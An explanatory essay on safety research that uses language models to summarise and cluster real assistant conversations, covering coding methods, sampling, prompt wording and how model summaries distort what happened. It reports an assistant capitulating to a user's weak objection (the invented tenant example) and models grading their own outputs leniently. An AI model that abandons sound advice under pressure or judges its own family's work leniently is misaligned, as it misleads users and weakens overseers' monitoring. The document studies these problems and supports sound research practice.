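# Summarising and Clustering Real User Conversations with a Language Model for Safety Research, and the Risks of Model-Assisted Qualitative Coding

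## What the method does and what qualitative coding is

Companies that run AI assistants keep records of millions of conversations. Safety researchers now use language models to summarise each conversation in a large sample of those records and group similar summaries. A person can then look through a few hundred named groups instead of a few hundred thousand conversations, and treat the groups as evidence of how people use an assistant and how it behaves. Social scientists have long done a version of this work by hand, called qualitative coding, and they met many of the same difficulties first.

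In an invented example, a tenant who is about to move out asks an assistant whether she can skip the last month's rent and let the landlord keep her deposit. The assistant advises against it because most leases forbid it. She replies that a friend did it and nothing happened, and the assistant says that in that case it sounds like a reasonable option. Some weeks later, a researcher draws a random sample of 100,000 conversations that includes hers. The researcher has written one question, called a facet, for a model to answer about every conversation in the sample: how does the assistant respond when the user disagrees? The model summarises the tenant's conversation in one sentence: the assistant withdrew its advice about rent after the user objected. Software turns this summary into an embedding, a list of numbers designed to place texts with similar meanings close together, and groups it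 with 600 nearby summaries in a cluster. A model reads some of the summaries and names the cluster "Assistant abandons sound advice under user pressure". The researcher reads the name, sees the count of 601, and concludes that the assistant tends to give in to its users.

Each step shortened the text and slightly changed its meaning. The summary left out the tenant's only argument, which relied on a friend. The cluster name describes the advice as sound, though nobody had checked it, and describes one mild remark as pressure. The cluster of 601 may include users who quoted their lease and were right.

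Small shifts of this kind also appear in real output. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced Anthropic's system for this work, gives several examples from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One user wanted a caption for a clip on why small businesses should use video marketing. The model's summary used "digital marketing" instead, and the conversation ended up in a cluster about social media captions on many topics. That hardly matters for counting what people ask for, but a researcher interested in video would have lost the conversation at the first step.

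Some facets need no clustering. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), the software tallies the answers when a facet is multiple-choice or asks for a number, and it can compute some facets, such as the number of user messages, without a model.

### Why safety researchers want it

Developers test a model before release with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, and with red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Tamkin and colleagues point out that both catch only the problems that somebody thought to look for. In one of their examples of what these tests miss, Clio found a large cluster of requests for search-engine keywords, all on the same topic and spread across many accounts. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading them one at a time would have had no reason to flag any.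 The accounts were automated and were working together to abuse the service, and Anthropic removed them.

Anthropic also ran the system after releasing a model in October 2024 that could operate a computer desktop. Its staff had tried to identify the risks beforehand but did not expect to have found them all.

Nobody could read the logs in full anyway. Users send millions of messages a day, while Tamkin and colleagues put the cost of running 100,000 conversations through Clio at $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent each. Reading also intrudes on people who have told an assistant about their private lives or their employer's business, and it exposes the reviewers to repetitive and sometimes distressing material. When Anthropic uses the system for research, therefore, its analysts see only the names, descriptions and sizes of clusters. (For enforcement of its rules, a small authorised group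 can trace results back to accounts.)

Anthropic acknowledges a drawback of that protection in *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026). A badly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the underlying conversations. For example, a researcher who cannot open the tenant's conversation will not find out about the friend.

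### Codes, codebooks and themes

Qualitative coding means attaching labels, called codes, to passages of text according to what they mean. The text may be interviews, field notes, letters or chat logs. Researchers code text to find patterns, count them, or both.

When several people share the coding, they usually write a codebook. Braun and Clarke (2023), in *Approaches to thematic analysis*, say that in the stricter kind of study each entry contains a label, a definition, instructions for recognising the code, exclusions and examples. An entry for the tenant's conversation might have the label "capitulation" and the definition "the assistant withdraws a claim after an objection that contains no new fact or argument". It would exclude cases in which the user corrects a real mistake. Unlike someone reading only the cluster name, a coder using this entry has to decide whether a friend's good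 luck counts as a new fact, and two careful coders could well decide differently.

A theme is a broader pattern that the researcher builds from codes or uses to organise them. Schools of qualitative research differ on how codes and themes relate, and some studies use the two words interchangeably.

Researchers can set codes beforehand, from a theory or an earlier study (deductive coding), or draw them from the data (inductive coding). Most projects mix the two. In *Faculty adoption of AI-assisted teaching tools in Chinese higher education*, an interview study at Shanghai University, two researchers began with 22 codes taken from established models of why people accept new technology. After coding the first five transcripts, they added three more from the data. One was for lecturers who used the tools because they had to, without coming to think any better of them. None of the original 22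 codes fit this group, and the new code later became the basis of a theme.

Safety research on conversation logs has the same two halves, and clustering is the inductive one. The deductive half consists of first-principles categories, which researchers define by reasoning about what would count as a harm before they sort any data, and classifiers, which are models that assign each conversation to one of a fixed set of categories or severity levels. Clustering is only partly "bottom-up" discovery, the term Anthropic uses in its announcement of *Clio* (2024) to contrast it with testing for known problems. The researcher chooses the subject, and the data determine which kinds appear within it. Tamkin and colleagues explain that the wording of the facet controls what goes into the summaries, and therefore which conversations end up near each other. A facet about disagreement, for example, will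 produce clusters about disagreement.

### Coding to measure and coding to interpret

Researchers may code text for quite different purposes, and some want to measure something. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities (2024)* gives the general form of a measurement claim as the amount of a concept in certain instances from a certain population. One example is the share of last month's consumer conversations in which the assistant capitulates. A share of this kind, in a defined population, is a prevalence.

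Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, divide the process of producing such a number into stages. Researchers start with a loose idea, such as giving in, and narrow it to an explicit definition. They use the definition to build instruments, such as instructions for coders or a classifier, and use the instruments to take measurements. Wallach and colleagues object that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the loose idea to the instrument, so nobody can say exactly what they measured. Clustering makes it easy to skip the definition, because the facet covers disagreement in general, a model names whatever groups form, and each named group gets a number before anyone has defined it.

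Other researchers want an interpretation. Braun and Clarke illustrate the difference with a student's survey of people with pernicious anaemia, a chronic illness. "Experiences with GPs" would be a topic summary, because it collects what patients said about their doctors. "GP lottery" is a theme in Braun and Clarke's fuller sense. It brings together patients who had unhelpful doctors and patients who had good doctors but worried that those doctors might retire or move away. Seeing the connection took long familiarity with the answers. Braun and Clarke argue that such themes can be stronger or weaker but not correct or incorrect, so a second coder has nothing to verify. Qualitative researchers disagree about whether language models have any place in such work.

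Most clusters are closer to the topic summary. Embeddings group summaries about similar subjects, so they would probably put the patient with a bad doctor and the patient worried about losing a good one in separate clusters. The output is easy to misread because a cluster's name sounds like an interpretation and the count beside it looks like a measurement.

The aim also determines which checks make sense. In *Reliability and Inter-rater Reliability in Qualitative Research*, McDonald, Schoenebeck and Forte (2019) reviewed qualitative papers from two leading conferences on how people use computers, and found that only about one in nine reported a statistical measure of agreement between coders. They argue that agreement matters when several coders must be consistent, when they apply an existing codebook or when the researchers intend to report numbers. But it can do harm when developing the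 codes is itself the analysis, because pressure to agree may lead coders to oversimplify the material. Agreement therefore matters for safety researchers who want to report how often something happens.

### Reliability and validity

McDonald and colleagues describe a measure as reliable to the degree that it gives the same answer each time, and valid to the degree that it gives the correct one. Reliability is much easier to demonstrate, because two people can code the same transcripts separately and compare results, or one model can code them twice. The usual statistic, Cohen's kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. In *How women respond to uncertainty in the context of genetic screening*, two coders using a seven-code codebook reached kappas between 0.70 and 0.88, which most readers would accept as good. These figures show that the coders applied "negative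 emotional response" to much the same passages, but not that the passages expressed that emotion.

A model can apply a code consistently but often where an expert thinks it does not belong. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (Liu, Esbenshade and colleagues, 2026), people and language models applied a 72-item codebook to messages that schoolteachers had sent to an AI platform, 2,560 in all. Four of the models coded messages a second time, and kappa between the two runs was at least 0.87. One of the codes, "Tiered Scaffolding", requires a coder to recognise that a teacher is adapting work for pupils at different levels, even though the teacher often does not say so. An education researcher compared pairs of codings without knowing who had produced them. When only one coding in a pair included this code, the researcher preferred that coding 86% of the time if a person had applied the code, and 27%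 of the time if a model had.

This example has limitations. The repeat-run figures cover the whole codebook rather than this code alone, there was only one expert, and each code had few comparisons (a median of 18). But the gap is wide, and there is a plausible explanation for it. A model that wrongly takes certain words as a sign of tiered teaching will do so again on the next run, so running it twice cannot expose the mistake. Human coders can have the same problem. For other codes in the same study, people who agreed fairly well with each other had applied a label too rarely in the expert's view.

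Validity also depends on how an instrument is used. Wallach and colleagues argue that an instrument good enough in one setting may fail in another, so researchers must re-examine it for each new purpose, and that high-stakes uses need stronger evidence.

### From hand coding to Anthropic Insights

Social scientists have been measuring abstract and contested ideas in this careful way for more than fifty years, and for much of that time people coded text by reading it. Topic models were the first widely used way to organise more text than any team could read. The best known, Latent Dirichlet Allocation, looks for sets of words that tend to occur in the same documents and treats each set as a topic. Its main advantage, according to *LLMs in Qualitative Research* (Salgado, Kendall and colleagues, 2026), was that researchers could follow what it did. They could inspect the words behind a topic,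 remove uninformative ones such as "said" and "think", and change the number of topics. But word counts are an imprecise way to study behaviour, because an assistant that gives in about the rent and one that stands firm use nearly the same words.

Embeddings let software group texts by meaning instead, and language models could then name the groups, which analysts used to do themselves. By 2024 several tools combined these steps. Tamkin and colleagues cite LLooM, TnT-LLM and software from the company Nomic as the tools most similar to Clio, and acknowledge that the core techniques were not new. However, nobody can trace a large model's choice of words the way analysts could trace a topic back to its vocabulary.

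In December 2024, Clio applied the method to new material, a million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. Each stage had privacy protections built in, and checks showed that the system identified the topics of conversations with high accuracy. In August 2026, Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and reported on a trial in which three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, had designed their own studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each.

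In its written advice on reading the results, Anthropic cautioned those groups that cluster names are Claude's interpretations. It also told them that the accuracy figures from 2024 apply to facets about topic, and that they should not cite those figures to support clusters about the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state. Anthropic recommends using classifiers to measure prevalence and clusters to examine what each category contains.

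According to that advice, the researcher with the tenant's conversation should not report 601 in 100,000 as the rate at which the assistant gives in. The researcher could still use the cluster as a reason to define giving in properly and look for cases. For any category this procedure produces, then, a researcher needs to ask when to believe it and for what purpose.

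## Choosing the conversations and the unit to be read

The researcher in the tenant example drew 100,000 conversations at random from a company's records, which few researchers can do. Researchers outside the companies mostly use public collections or conversations that people have agreed to share. Each source leaves out different people, and clustering cannot reveal patterns that appear only in the missing conversations.

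### Logs, public collections and donated histories

A provider's own logs come closest to a full record, but researchers remove a good deal before they sample. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) drew about 1.1 million conversations from OpenAI's records. It excluded business customers, logged-out users, users who gave an age under 18, users who had opted out of model training, deleted conversations and banned accounts. There are good reasons for most of these exclusions, but they make the sample less useful for safety research because one would expect to find harm among teenagers and banned accounts.

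A company's logs also cover only its own users. Chatterji and colleagues found that 4.2% of ChatGPT messages concerned programming, and contrasted this with an earlier study of Claude, where the figure was 33% of conversations that might involve a job task. That restriction means the two figures are not strictly comparable, but Chatterji and colleagues believe that part of the gap comes from differences in who uses each product.

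Anyone can download and read the public collections. WildChat comes from a service on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, where people got free access to OpenAI's models in return for letting their conversations be published. LMSYS-Chat-1M comes from a demonstration of a model called Vicuna and from Chatbot Arena, where visitors compare models. When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on both, they found that many WildChat users wanted prompts for the image generator Midjourney. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, more people were testing what the models would do, and one large cluster was named "Generate extreme sexual, hateful, and abusive content". A researcher who knew nothing about Chatbot Arena could easily take that cluster as evidence of what ordinary users want.

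In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) measured WildChat's skew by comparing it with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. The table gives the share of conversations in four subject areas. Low-activity users were active on at most ten days, and high-activity users on 26 or more.

| Subject | Copilot, low activity | Copilot, high activity | WildChat, low activity |
|---|---|---|---|
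| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% | 14.5% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% | 0.6% |

Even WildChat's occasional users look more like enthusiasts than Copilot's most frequent users. Some of the difference may come from how Hicke and Tomlinson processed the two datasets. They found large numbers of WildChat prompts built on identical templates, which suggests that software sent them, and dropped the WildChat data from September 2024 onwards, when these prompts were most common.

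WildChat conversations are also short. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) count an average of 1.7 turns per conversation, where a turn is one user message and its reply. The average was 6.0 in the ChatGPT histories of 300 people who gave the researchers their exported data. Nearly 95% of WildChat users appear only once. WildChat users also knew beforehand that others would read what they wrote, and may have written differently as a result.

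Donated chat histories partly avoid that last problem, because people wrote much of the material before anyone asked for it. Rutgers University's *A year of what people ask AI*, the main page of its State of the Prompt project, describes a panel of 73,852 people in the United States who shared their ChatGPT conversations for the twelve months to June 2026. The published figures cover 3.4 million conversations from the 65,689 adults in the panel.

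Donated conversations come only from people willing to share them. In the study behind *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 2,884 people were eligible to donate their ChatGPT history, and 767 of them (about 27%) completed the study and donated. People with something painful or incriminating in their history have the most reason to refuse, and donors can delete conversations before exporting the rest. Recruiters also restrict who can donate. Karnam and colleagues required at least 100 conversations over at least 90 days, and their final group was 61% male and included only four people aged 65 or over. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which has the same title as an earlier OpenAI study, draws on histories from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. It does not cover people who use AI mainly through WhatsApp, a search engine or Google's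 Gemini.

Reweighting a skewed collection until its mix of topics matches the population of interest may not be enough to correct it. In *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling*, Suh and Chang (2026) trained a classifier to guess which of seven public datasets a conversation came from, using only the user's messages and removing giveaways such as name placeholders. It was right 53% of the time, compared with 14% by chance. When they took pairs of datasets and selected subsets with the same mix of topics, purposes, kinds of follow-up and lengths, accuracy fell by only three to six percentage points, to between 75% and 83%, compared with 50% by chance. The users evidently differed in ways that the categories did not capture. Finding the same pattern in a second, differently collected dataset is therefore better evidence than finding it in any reweighted version of the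 first.

The mix of topics also depends on when the conversations are sampled. According to Rutgers University, questions about schoolwork climb in late August and fall by half over the winter break. Tamkin and colleagues took their million-conversation sample of general use from eight days in October 2024, so its share of homework conversations reflects use during term time.

### Random samples and screening

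In a simple random sample, every unit has the same chance of selection, which makes the sample easy to defend, but researchers can easily be careless about what the units are. Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly for some analyses. For others, they sampled the assistant's replies and then kept one per conversation, which favours long conversations because they contain more replies.

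Sampling by reply instead of by conversation can greatly change the estimated rate of a behaviour. Suppose that 900 of every 1,000 conversations contain two replies and the other 100 contain twenty. The long conversations are 10% of the total but hold 2,000 of the 3,800 replies, or 53%. If the assistant gives in to the user in 1% of short conversations and 5% of long ones, the rate across conversations is 1.4%. A small sample drawn by reply would give an estimate of about 3.1%, even if the model that read the transcripts made no errors.

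Random sampling finds too few examples when the behaviour is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 is relevant, a sample of 100,000 will contain about ten. Researchers therefore often screen first with a cheap model, which answers a yes-or-no question about every conversation. Only those that get a "yes" go on to the summariser. Before the 2024 US election, Tamkin and colleagues used a small model to ask whether each conversation related to US politics or voting, "even if only loosely". Such broad wording lets in irrelevant conversations that a later step can discard, but it reduces the number of relevant ones that are lost for good. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how assistants may undermine users' own judgement, also screened its 1.5 million Claude conversations.

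Researchers usually report the share of relevant conversations that a screener keeps. Suppose a million conversations include 10,000 in which the user disagrees with the assistant, and a screener keeps 9,000 of them. If the 1,000 it misses are a random selection, the loss does little harm, because each kind of disagreement still makes up roughly the same share of the sample.

Now suppose that 9,000 of the users object openly, while 1,000 object as the tenant did, by mentioning a friend for whom things turned out fine. The screener detects every open objection and none of the indirect ones, so it still keeps 90%. Suppose also that the assistant gives in to 10% of the open objections and 60% of the indirect ones. In the full set, the assistant gives in 900 plus 600 times, or 15% of the time. In the screened set, it gives in 900 times, or 10%. The researcher reports a rate that is a third too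 low and misses 600 of the 1,500 cases. The researcher also sees no cluster of indirect objections, which the assistant handles worst.

The screened data would not reveal the loss, so someone has to search a large sample of the rejects. Here the lost conversations make up about one in a thousand of the rejects, so a check of 1,000 would find one on average. A stronger model reading 50,000 would find about fifty, enough for a person to notice that they are all of one kind.

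Screening conversations by main subject can miss many relevant ones. In Rutgers University's figures on health, a model that picked one main subject for each conversation from a list of 28 chose health for 10% of them. A classifier that checked every conversation for health content found it in 22%, partly because it also counted emotional support. A researcher who wanted health conversations in that broader sense but screened by main subject would still have missed more than half of them.

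### Messages, excerpts, conversations and people

The researcher also has to decide how much text to give the model at once and what counts as one case. The smallest usual unit is a single message. Chatterji and colleagues took one message from each conversation and gave their classifiers some of the messages before it. OpenAI also counts messages in its public usage statistics. This works well for finding out what people ask for, but badly for the tenant, whose story spans four messages: a question, advice, an objection and a reversal. The last message, in which the assistant calls her plan a reasonable option, looks harmless when read alone.

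An excerpt, meaning a run of consecutive messages, may include the reversal and still mislead. A user who writes "great, then I'll never pay rent again" is probably joking, but the evidence for that may be in the tone of earlier messages. (Tamkin and colleagues warn that a model can miss sarcasm in any case.) An excerpt can also omit a later correction. If the assistant told the tenant two messages later to check her lease before doing anything, an excerpt that stopped at the reversal would show the failure but not the correction.

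Researchers sometimes create excerpts unintentionally. When Tamkin and colleagues sampled by reply, they gave the model a transcript that ended at the chosen reply, so the tenant's conversation might have stopped at the original sound advice. Hicke and Tomlinson cut the middle out of any message longer than 5,000 characters. The model in the Rutgers project read only the person's messages to name each conversation's subject, but those messages alone would be useless for judging how the assistant behaved.

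Reading whole conversations solves most of this but raises the problem of mixed topics. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai, its consumer service, span several topics, yet its system places each conversation in only one cluster. In a sample of 250,000, about 25,000 conversations would therefore have at least one topic left uncounted. Less harmful topics may be lost more often. When Tamkin and colleagues checked summaries by hand, they found that the most common fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics, and that the model tended to keep the more harmful ones. If the tenant had spent an hour on a cover letter before asking about her deposit, the summary might mention only the rent. Clusters about harm would then gain conversations that could have gone to clusters about cover letters.

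One remedy is to split conversations before summarising them. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (Wang, Bilal and Zaman, 2026) divided the histories of 2,626 paid volunteers into about 395,000 "subchats". The software left any session of ten or fewer user prompts whole. In longer sessions, it started a new subchat whenever a reasonably long prompt shared no uncommon word with the previous prompt. This rule takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it will miss a change of subject in a short session, and it can split a single topic when the user rephrases. Researchers can also record a main and a secondary subject for each conversation, as the Rutgers project does.

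The largest unit is a person's use over time, and analysing it can give very different results from counting conversations. About 10% of the conversations in the Rutgers data are mainly about health, but 49% of the people had at least one conversation with health as a main or secondary subject. Trends can differ too. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the average number of user messages per Copilot conversation rose by about half over six months in 2024, but fell among moderately active individuals. The rise came from new users with different habits, not from people learning to hold longer exchanges. By contrast, Chatterji and colleagues attribute the falling share of work messages on ChatGPT mainly to changes within groups of existing users. A safety researcher therefore cannot tell from a trend across conversations whether an assistant is changing the people who use it.

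A single conversation also cannot show that the tenant asks for reassurance every night, or that someone has divided a harmful project among several assistants. Following individuals would help with the first, but it requires linked records, and Anthropic draws a fresh random sample for each study. None of these units shows what happened afterwards, such as whether the tenant paid her rent.

### Trying out a question on public data

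Whatever the unit, researchers need to test a facet on conversations that someone can read. Anthropic's own staff revise their questions over several weeks. The outside groups in its 2026 pilot could not, because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. Instead, the groups tested their questions on WildChat, where they could compare the model's answers with the conversations, and then had one last chance to revise (Anthropic, 2026). Some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations.

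Anthropic's explanation is that WildChat, unlike Claude's traffic, leans towards casual and creative use. A question that works on WildChat could therefore give misleading answers on Claude's traffic. For example, a facet might cover how the user reacts when the assistant's first attempt falls short. With stories and image prompts, users tend to say what they would like changed, and the summaries make sense. In a programming session, the user may just paste in an error message, but the model still has to report a reaction and may call it frustration. Thousands of such summaries would form a convincing cluster of frustrated programmers, even though the users had only pasted in error messages.

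WildChat conversations are also short, averaging 1.7 turns. Many end before the user has replied to the model, so even a large sample does little to test a facet about disagreement.

The trial did not prevent one failure. When Anthropic's staff reviewed the finished clusters, they removed a whole facet from the Oxford group's results because they strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had produced misleading descriptions.

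A pilot on WildChat can still expose an ambiguous word or an instruction that the model ignores. To test whether the question suits the real logs, a researcher could choose pilot conversations that resemble them in subject and length, then run the question on a small sample of the logs before the full study. If the facet allows the answer "not applicable", even someone who cannot open the conversations can use the share of such answers to judge the fit. A rise from 5% in the pilot to 60% in the logs would mean that the question does not suit most of the real conversations.

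## Writing the question that the model answers about each conversation

A facet is only part of the prompt given to the summarising model, and the rest of the prompt also affects the answer. Tamkin and colleagues published the prompt that Clio used in 2024, and Anthropic indicated in August 2026 that the current version is substantially the same.

### Clio's instructions to the summariser

The prompt contains a transcript, one question about it, and instructions for the answer. Asking one question at a time makes the answers comparable, because every summary covers the same aspect of its conversation. But the summaries omit anything outside the question, so it can't inform the clustering. A researcher who asked about tasks and later wants to study tone has to run the model over the whole sample again.

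The model must "assume neither good nor bad faith". Someone who asks how to open a lock without a key may be a burglar or may have left the key indoors, and if the model guessed which, the clusters would reflect its guesses. But a model that is too careful about motive may also leave out evidence of it, such as the user mentioning that the flat belongs to a former partner. The conversation would then be grouped with those of people who have locked themselves out.

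Tamkin and colleagues also tell the model not to hesitate over harmful or sensitive topics, because monitoring depends on specific descriptions. Without this instruction, a cautious model might write "the user asked about a sensitive chemical topic", which could describe a chemistry student or someone planning a poisoning. The instruction probably also produces more false alarms. Anthropic says that Claude already tends to name an issue when asked to characterise a conversation, even if the issue is minor. (Similar wording in a later prompt makes cluster names more severe.)

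To protect users, the summary must leave out identifying details and all proper nouns. This also removes facts that a safety researcher may need, such as which candidate a false claim was about. In the tenant's case, it removes the country, so a reader of the summary can't tell whether the assistant's first advice was legally correct.

Answers must be in English, whatever the language of the conversation. A Japanese question about deposits can then be grouped with the same question in Spanish, but the model has to translate and condense in one step, and it could easily turn a polite Japanese refusal into agreement. Answers must also be at most two sentences long. Short summaries take little compute to produce and are easy to compare, but the limit is the same for a conversation of forty messages as for a conversation of two.

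The prompt's instruction to "avoid mentioning Claude/the chatbot" suits questions about users much better than questions about the assistant. It removes needless words from a summary of what a user asked for, but for a facet about how the assistant behaves, it discourages the model from naming the subject of the question. The prompt is also inconsistent, since one of its three sample answers contains the phrase "the AI system refused the requests".

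Tamkin and colleagues write the first words of some answers themselves, a technique called prefilling. For the facet about requests, the answer always begins "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". The fixed opening keeps the summaries uniform, but it doesn't fit conversations in which the user made no request.

The facets vary in length. The one about requests is a single short question, but the one about language needs several sentences of rules. The model must ignore programming languages, write "Arabic" rather than the name of a regional variety, and disregard anything before the user's first request. A question about deference is less factual than one about language, so it will need at least as much care.

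### One conversation under three facets

The summary of the tenant's conversation, in which the assistant gave way after she mentioned her friend, depends heavily on the choice of facet. For each of three facets, the table gives an invented summary and the conversations that would probably lie near it.

| Facet | Summary | Likely neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| What task is the user working on? | The user asked whether to withhold the last month's rent and forfeit the deposit. | Questions about deposits, notice periods and repairs |
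| What is the user's emotional state? | The user seemed relaxed about the risk of breaking a lease. | Relaxed users asking about tax deadlines, old food or mild symptoms |
| How does the assistant respond to disagreement? | The assistant withdrew its advice after the user described a friend's experience. | Assistants that dropped a correct date, a dosage warning or a bug report |

Summaries written for the first facet omit the reversal, so a researcher could read every cluster about renting and never learn that the assistant changed its answer. Under the third facet, renting hardly matters, and the tenant is grouped with people who have in common only how the assistant treated them. No clustering method could recover this grouping from the first set of summaries, because they don't contain the words it depends on.

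The emotional summary has a different problem. The tenant said nothing about her feelings. The model inferred from one remark about a friend that she was relaxed, but she could just as well have been desperate for money.

### Questions that force an answer

Forced categorisation means asking for a judgement about every conversation, including those that offer no basis for one. Anthropic gives the example of a hypothetical facet about the user's attitude to running. If a user asks for book recommendations, Claude might answer that the user dislikes running, because reading suggests a preference for sitting still.

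In safety research, the same mistake produces false reports of harm. If 50 of 1,000 conversations contain a real problem and a facet asks what the assistant did wrong, all 1,000 receive an answer and enter a cluster that describes a problem. The 950 ordinary conversations largely determine which clusters form, and the 50 real cases may be scattered among complaints about long answers or missing caveats. A researcher who sees only cluster names and counts cannot tell the real cases from the others. Anthropic strongly recommends against drawing any conclusions about harm from facets of this kind.

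The simplest remedy is to let the model give an answer such as "nothing notable". These summaries should have nearly identical embeddings and form their own clusters, which the researcher can set aside. But when problems are rare, the model has to give this answer very reliably. If it still names a problem in 5% of the 950 ordinary conversations, it adds about 48 false cases to the 50 real ones, and about half of the remaining summaries are wrong.

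Anthropic also suggests running a separate classifier first and clustering only the conversations it flags. Say the classifier catches 45 of the 50 problems and wrongly flags 19 of the ordinary conversations. The summariser then receives 64 conversations, 30% of which are ordinary. It still needs the "nothing notable" option, since otherwise it will invent a problem for each of the 19. The classifier also misses five real cases, and as with any screener, these may all be of one kind.

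Some questions avoid the difficulty because "no" is an ordinary answer to them. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* measured which of 11 user behaviours were present in each of 9,830 conversations. Clio similarly rates how concerning a conversation is from 1 to 5, where 1 means "not concerning at all" and the example is a friendly chat about books. Researchers who ask questions like these lose the chance to find a behaviour that nobody had listed.

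### How model summaries distort a conversation

Even with a well-written question, a summary can be wrong about what happened in the conversation. In the closest test to Clio's task, *DIAL-SUMMER*, Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, summarise 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, each 4 to 20 turns long. Trained annotators then compared every summary with its conversation.

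In 29.7% of the summaries, the model left out at least one whole turn other than a greeting, usually from the middle of the conversation. The summaries ran from two to nine sentences and were supposed to include all necessary details, so summaries limited to two sentences would probably leave out more. In the tenant's case, the middle turns contain the first advice and the objection. Without them, the summary would include only the assistant's approval of her plan.

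The annotators found at least one hallucination in 70.3% of the summaries. Ramnath and colleagues used the word broadly, to cover changed meanings, wrongly connected facts, and events told in the wrong order as well as outright inventions. They describe a common case of wrong order in which the user asks for something, the assistant asks a clarifying question, and the user adds a requirement, which the summary moves into the first request. If a summary did this to the tenant's conversation, her friend would appear in her opening question, and the assistant would seem to have given one consistent answer instead of reversing itself, even though every fact in the summary was true.

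In 20.8% of the summaries, the model stated a speaker's claim as fact. Often the claim was a user's opening explanation of why they were asking. A person who writes "I'm a nurse" before a question about lethal doses may not be one. A safety researcher would draw quite different conclusions from "a nurse asked about lethal doses" and "a user who claimed to be a nurse asked about lethal doses".

Researchers cannot rely on a second model to catch all this. Ramnath and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. GPT-5 detected missed turns with a balanced accuracy of 83%, where guessing would score 50%. None of the four scored above 56% at detecting changes of meaning.

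Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, tested four small or older models on 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. They cut each text into thirds and used embeddings to see which third the summary resembled most. By their threshold, 5.94% of summaries leaned clearly towards the beginning. That share is small, but it matters here because an assistant can only give in after it has taken a position, so the relevant behaviour tends to come late. One remedy they single out is to summarise the beginning, middle and end separately, with the same word limit for each, and join the results.

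They also had a model classify each text and its summary as positive, negative or neutral, and the two labels differed in 21.86% of cases. Most of these changes were between neutral and either positive or negative. Reversals, such as praise turning into criticism, were rare, and some of the differences may be the classifying model's mistakes. But a facet about emotion depends on such distinctions. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which in chat logs would make satisfied users look indifferent. Larger models can slant summaries too. Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, compared 27 summarisation models on news stories and found that their summaries often framed events more than human-written ones did, especially in science and public health.

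Language models' summaries also tend to overgeneralise. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They checked whether the summaries turned a claim about some patients into one about patients in general, a past result into a present truth, or a finding into a recommendation. For a set of medical articles, they also compared the models' summaries with ones written by experts. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries.

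The equivalent error in summarising a chat log is to turn a single event into a habit. "The assistant accepted one unsupported claim" becomes "the assistant accepts unsupported claims", and a few hundred such summaries look like evidence of a settled disposition. When Peters and Chin-Yee told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the odds of a broad conclusion almost doubled. The odds were 76% lower at a temperature of 0, which makes the output least random, than at 0.7. Clio's summariser ran at 0.2. The Claude models they tested overgeneralised least. Scientific abstracts are very different from chats, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

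The evidence on dialect is less direct, as it comes from experiments that did not involve summaries. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English (2026)* reports that six models preferred to continue text in standard American English even when the user was writing in African American English, and that grammar triggered this most. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that reward models, which score answers during training, matched human preferences about 4% less accurately on African American Language. A model could also misread dialect when summarising. In African American English, for example, "she been paid the rent", with stress on "been", means that she paid it long ago, but a model that read this as faulty standard English might report that somebody had paid her. A pilot should therefore include conversations in the dialects and languages that the real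 sample contains, and somebody who speaks them should check the summaries.

People make mistakes in summaries too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet (2026)* lists earlier studies in which readers preferred model summaries to human ones and found fewer made-up details in them, though it also questions how well those studies were controlled. For clustering, whether the errors follow a pattern matters more than how many there are on average. Random errors scatter conversations across clusters, but summaries that consistently omit the middle of a conversation or broaden its claims can produce a cluster through those errors alone.

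### When the summariser and the assistant are related

Anthropic uses Claude to read conversations with Claude. In Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), for example, researchers used the company's analysis tool to study how often Claude was sycophantic (praised or validated people excessively) and how the rate varied by subject. If a model is lenient towards text written by models in its own family, such a study will underestimate how often Claude is sycophantic.

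No experiment described here tested this for open-ended summaries, but several tested it for models that grade answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) used tasks where a program could check whether an answer met a requirement. It counted how often each model wrongly passed a failed requirement, in its own answers and in those of unrelated models. On a set of programming problems, GPT-5 made this mistake about 20 times as often for its own code as for code by unrelated models, although such mistakes were rare overall because it judged 97% of all requirements there correctly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the mistake 1.8 times as often for its own code, but showed no clear bias on the other two benchmarks, which covered following instructions and medical chat.

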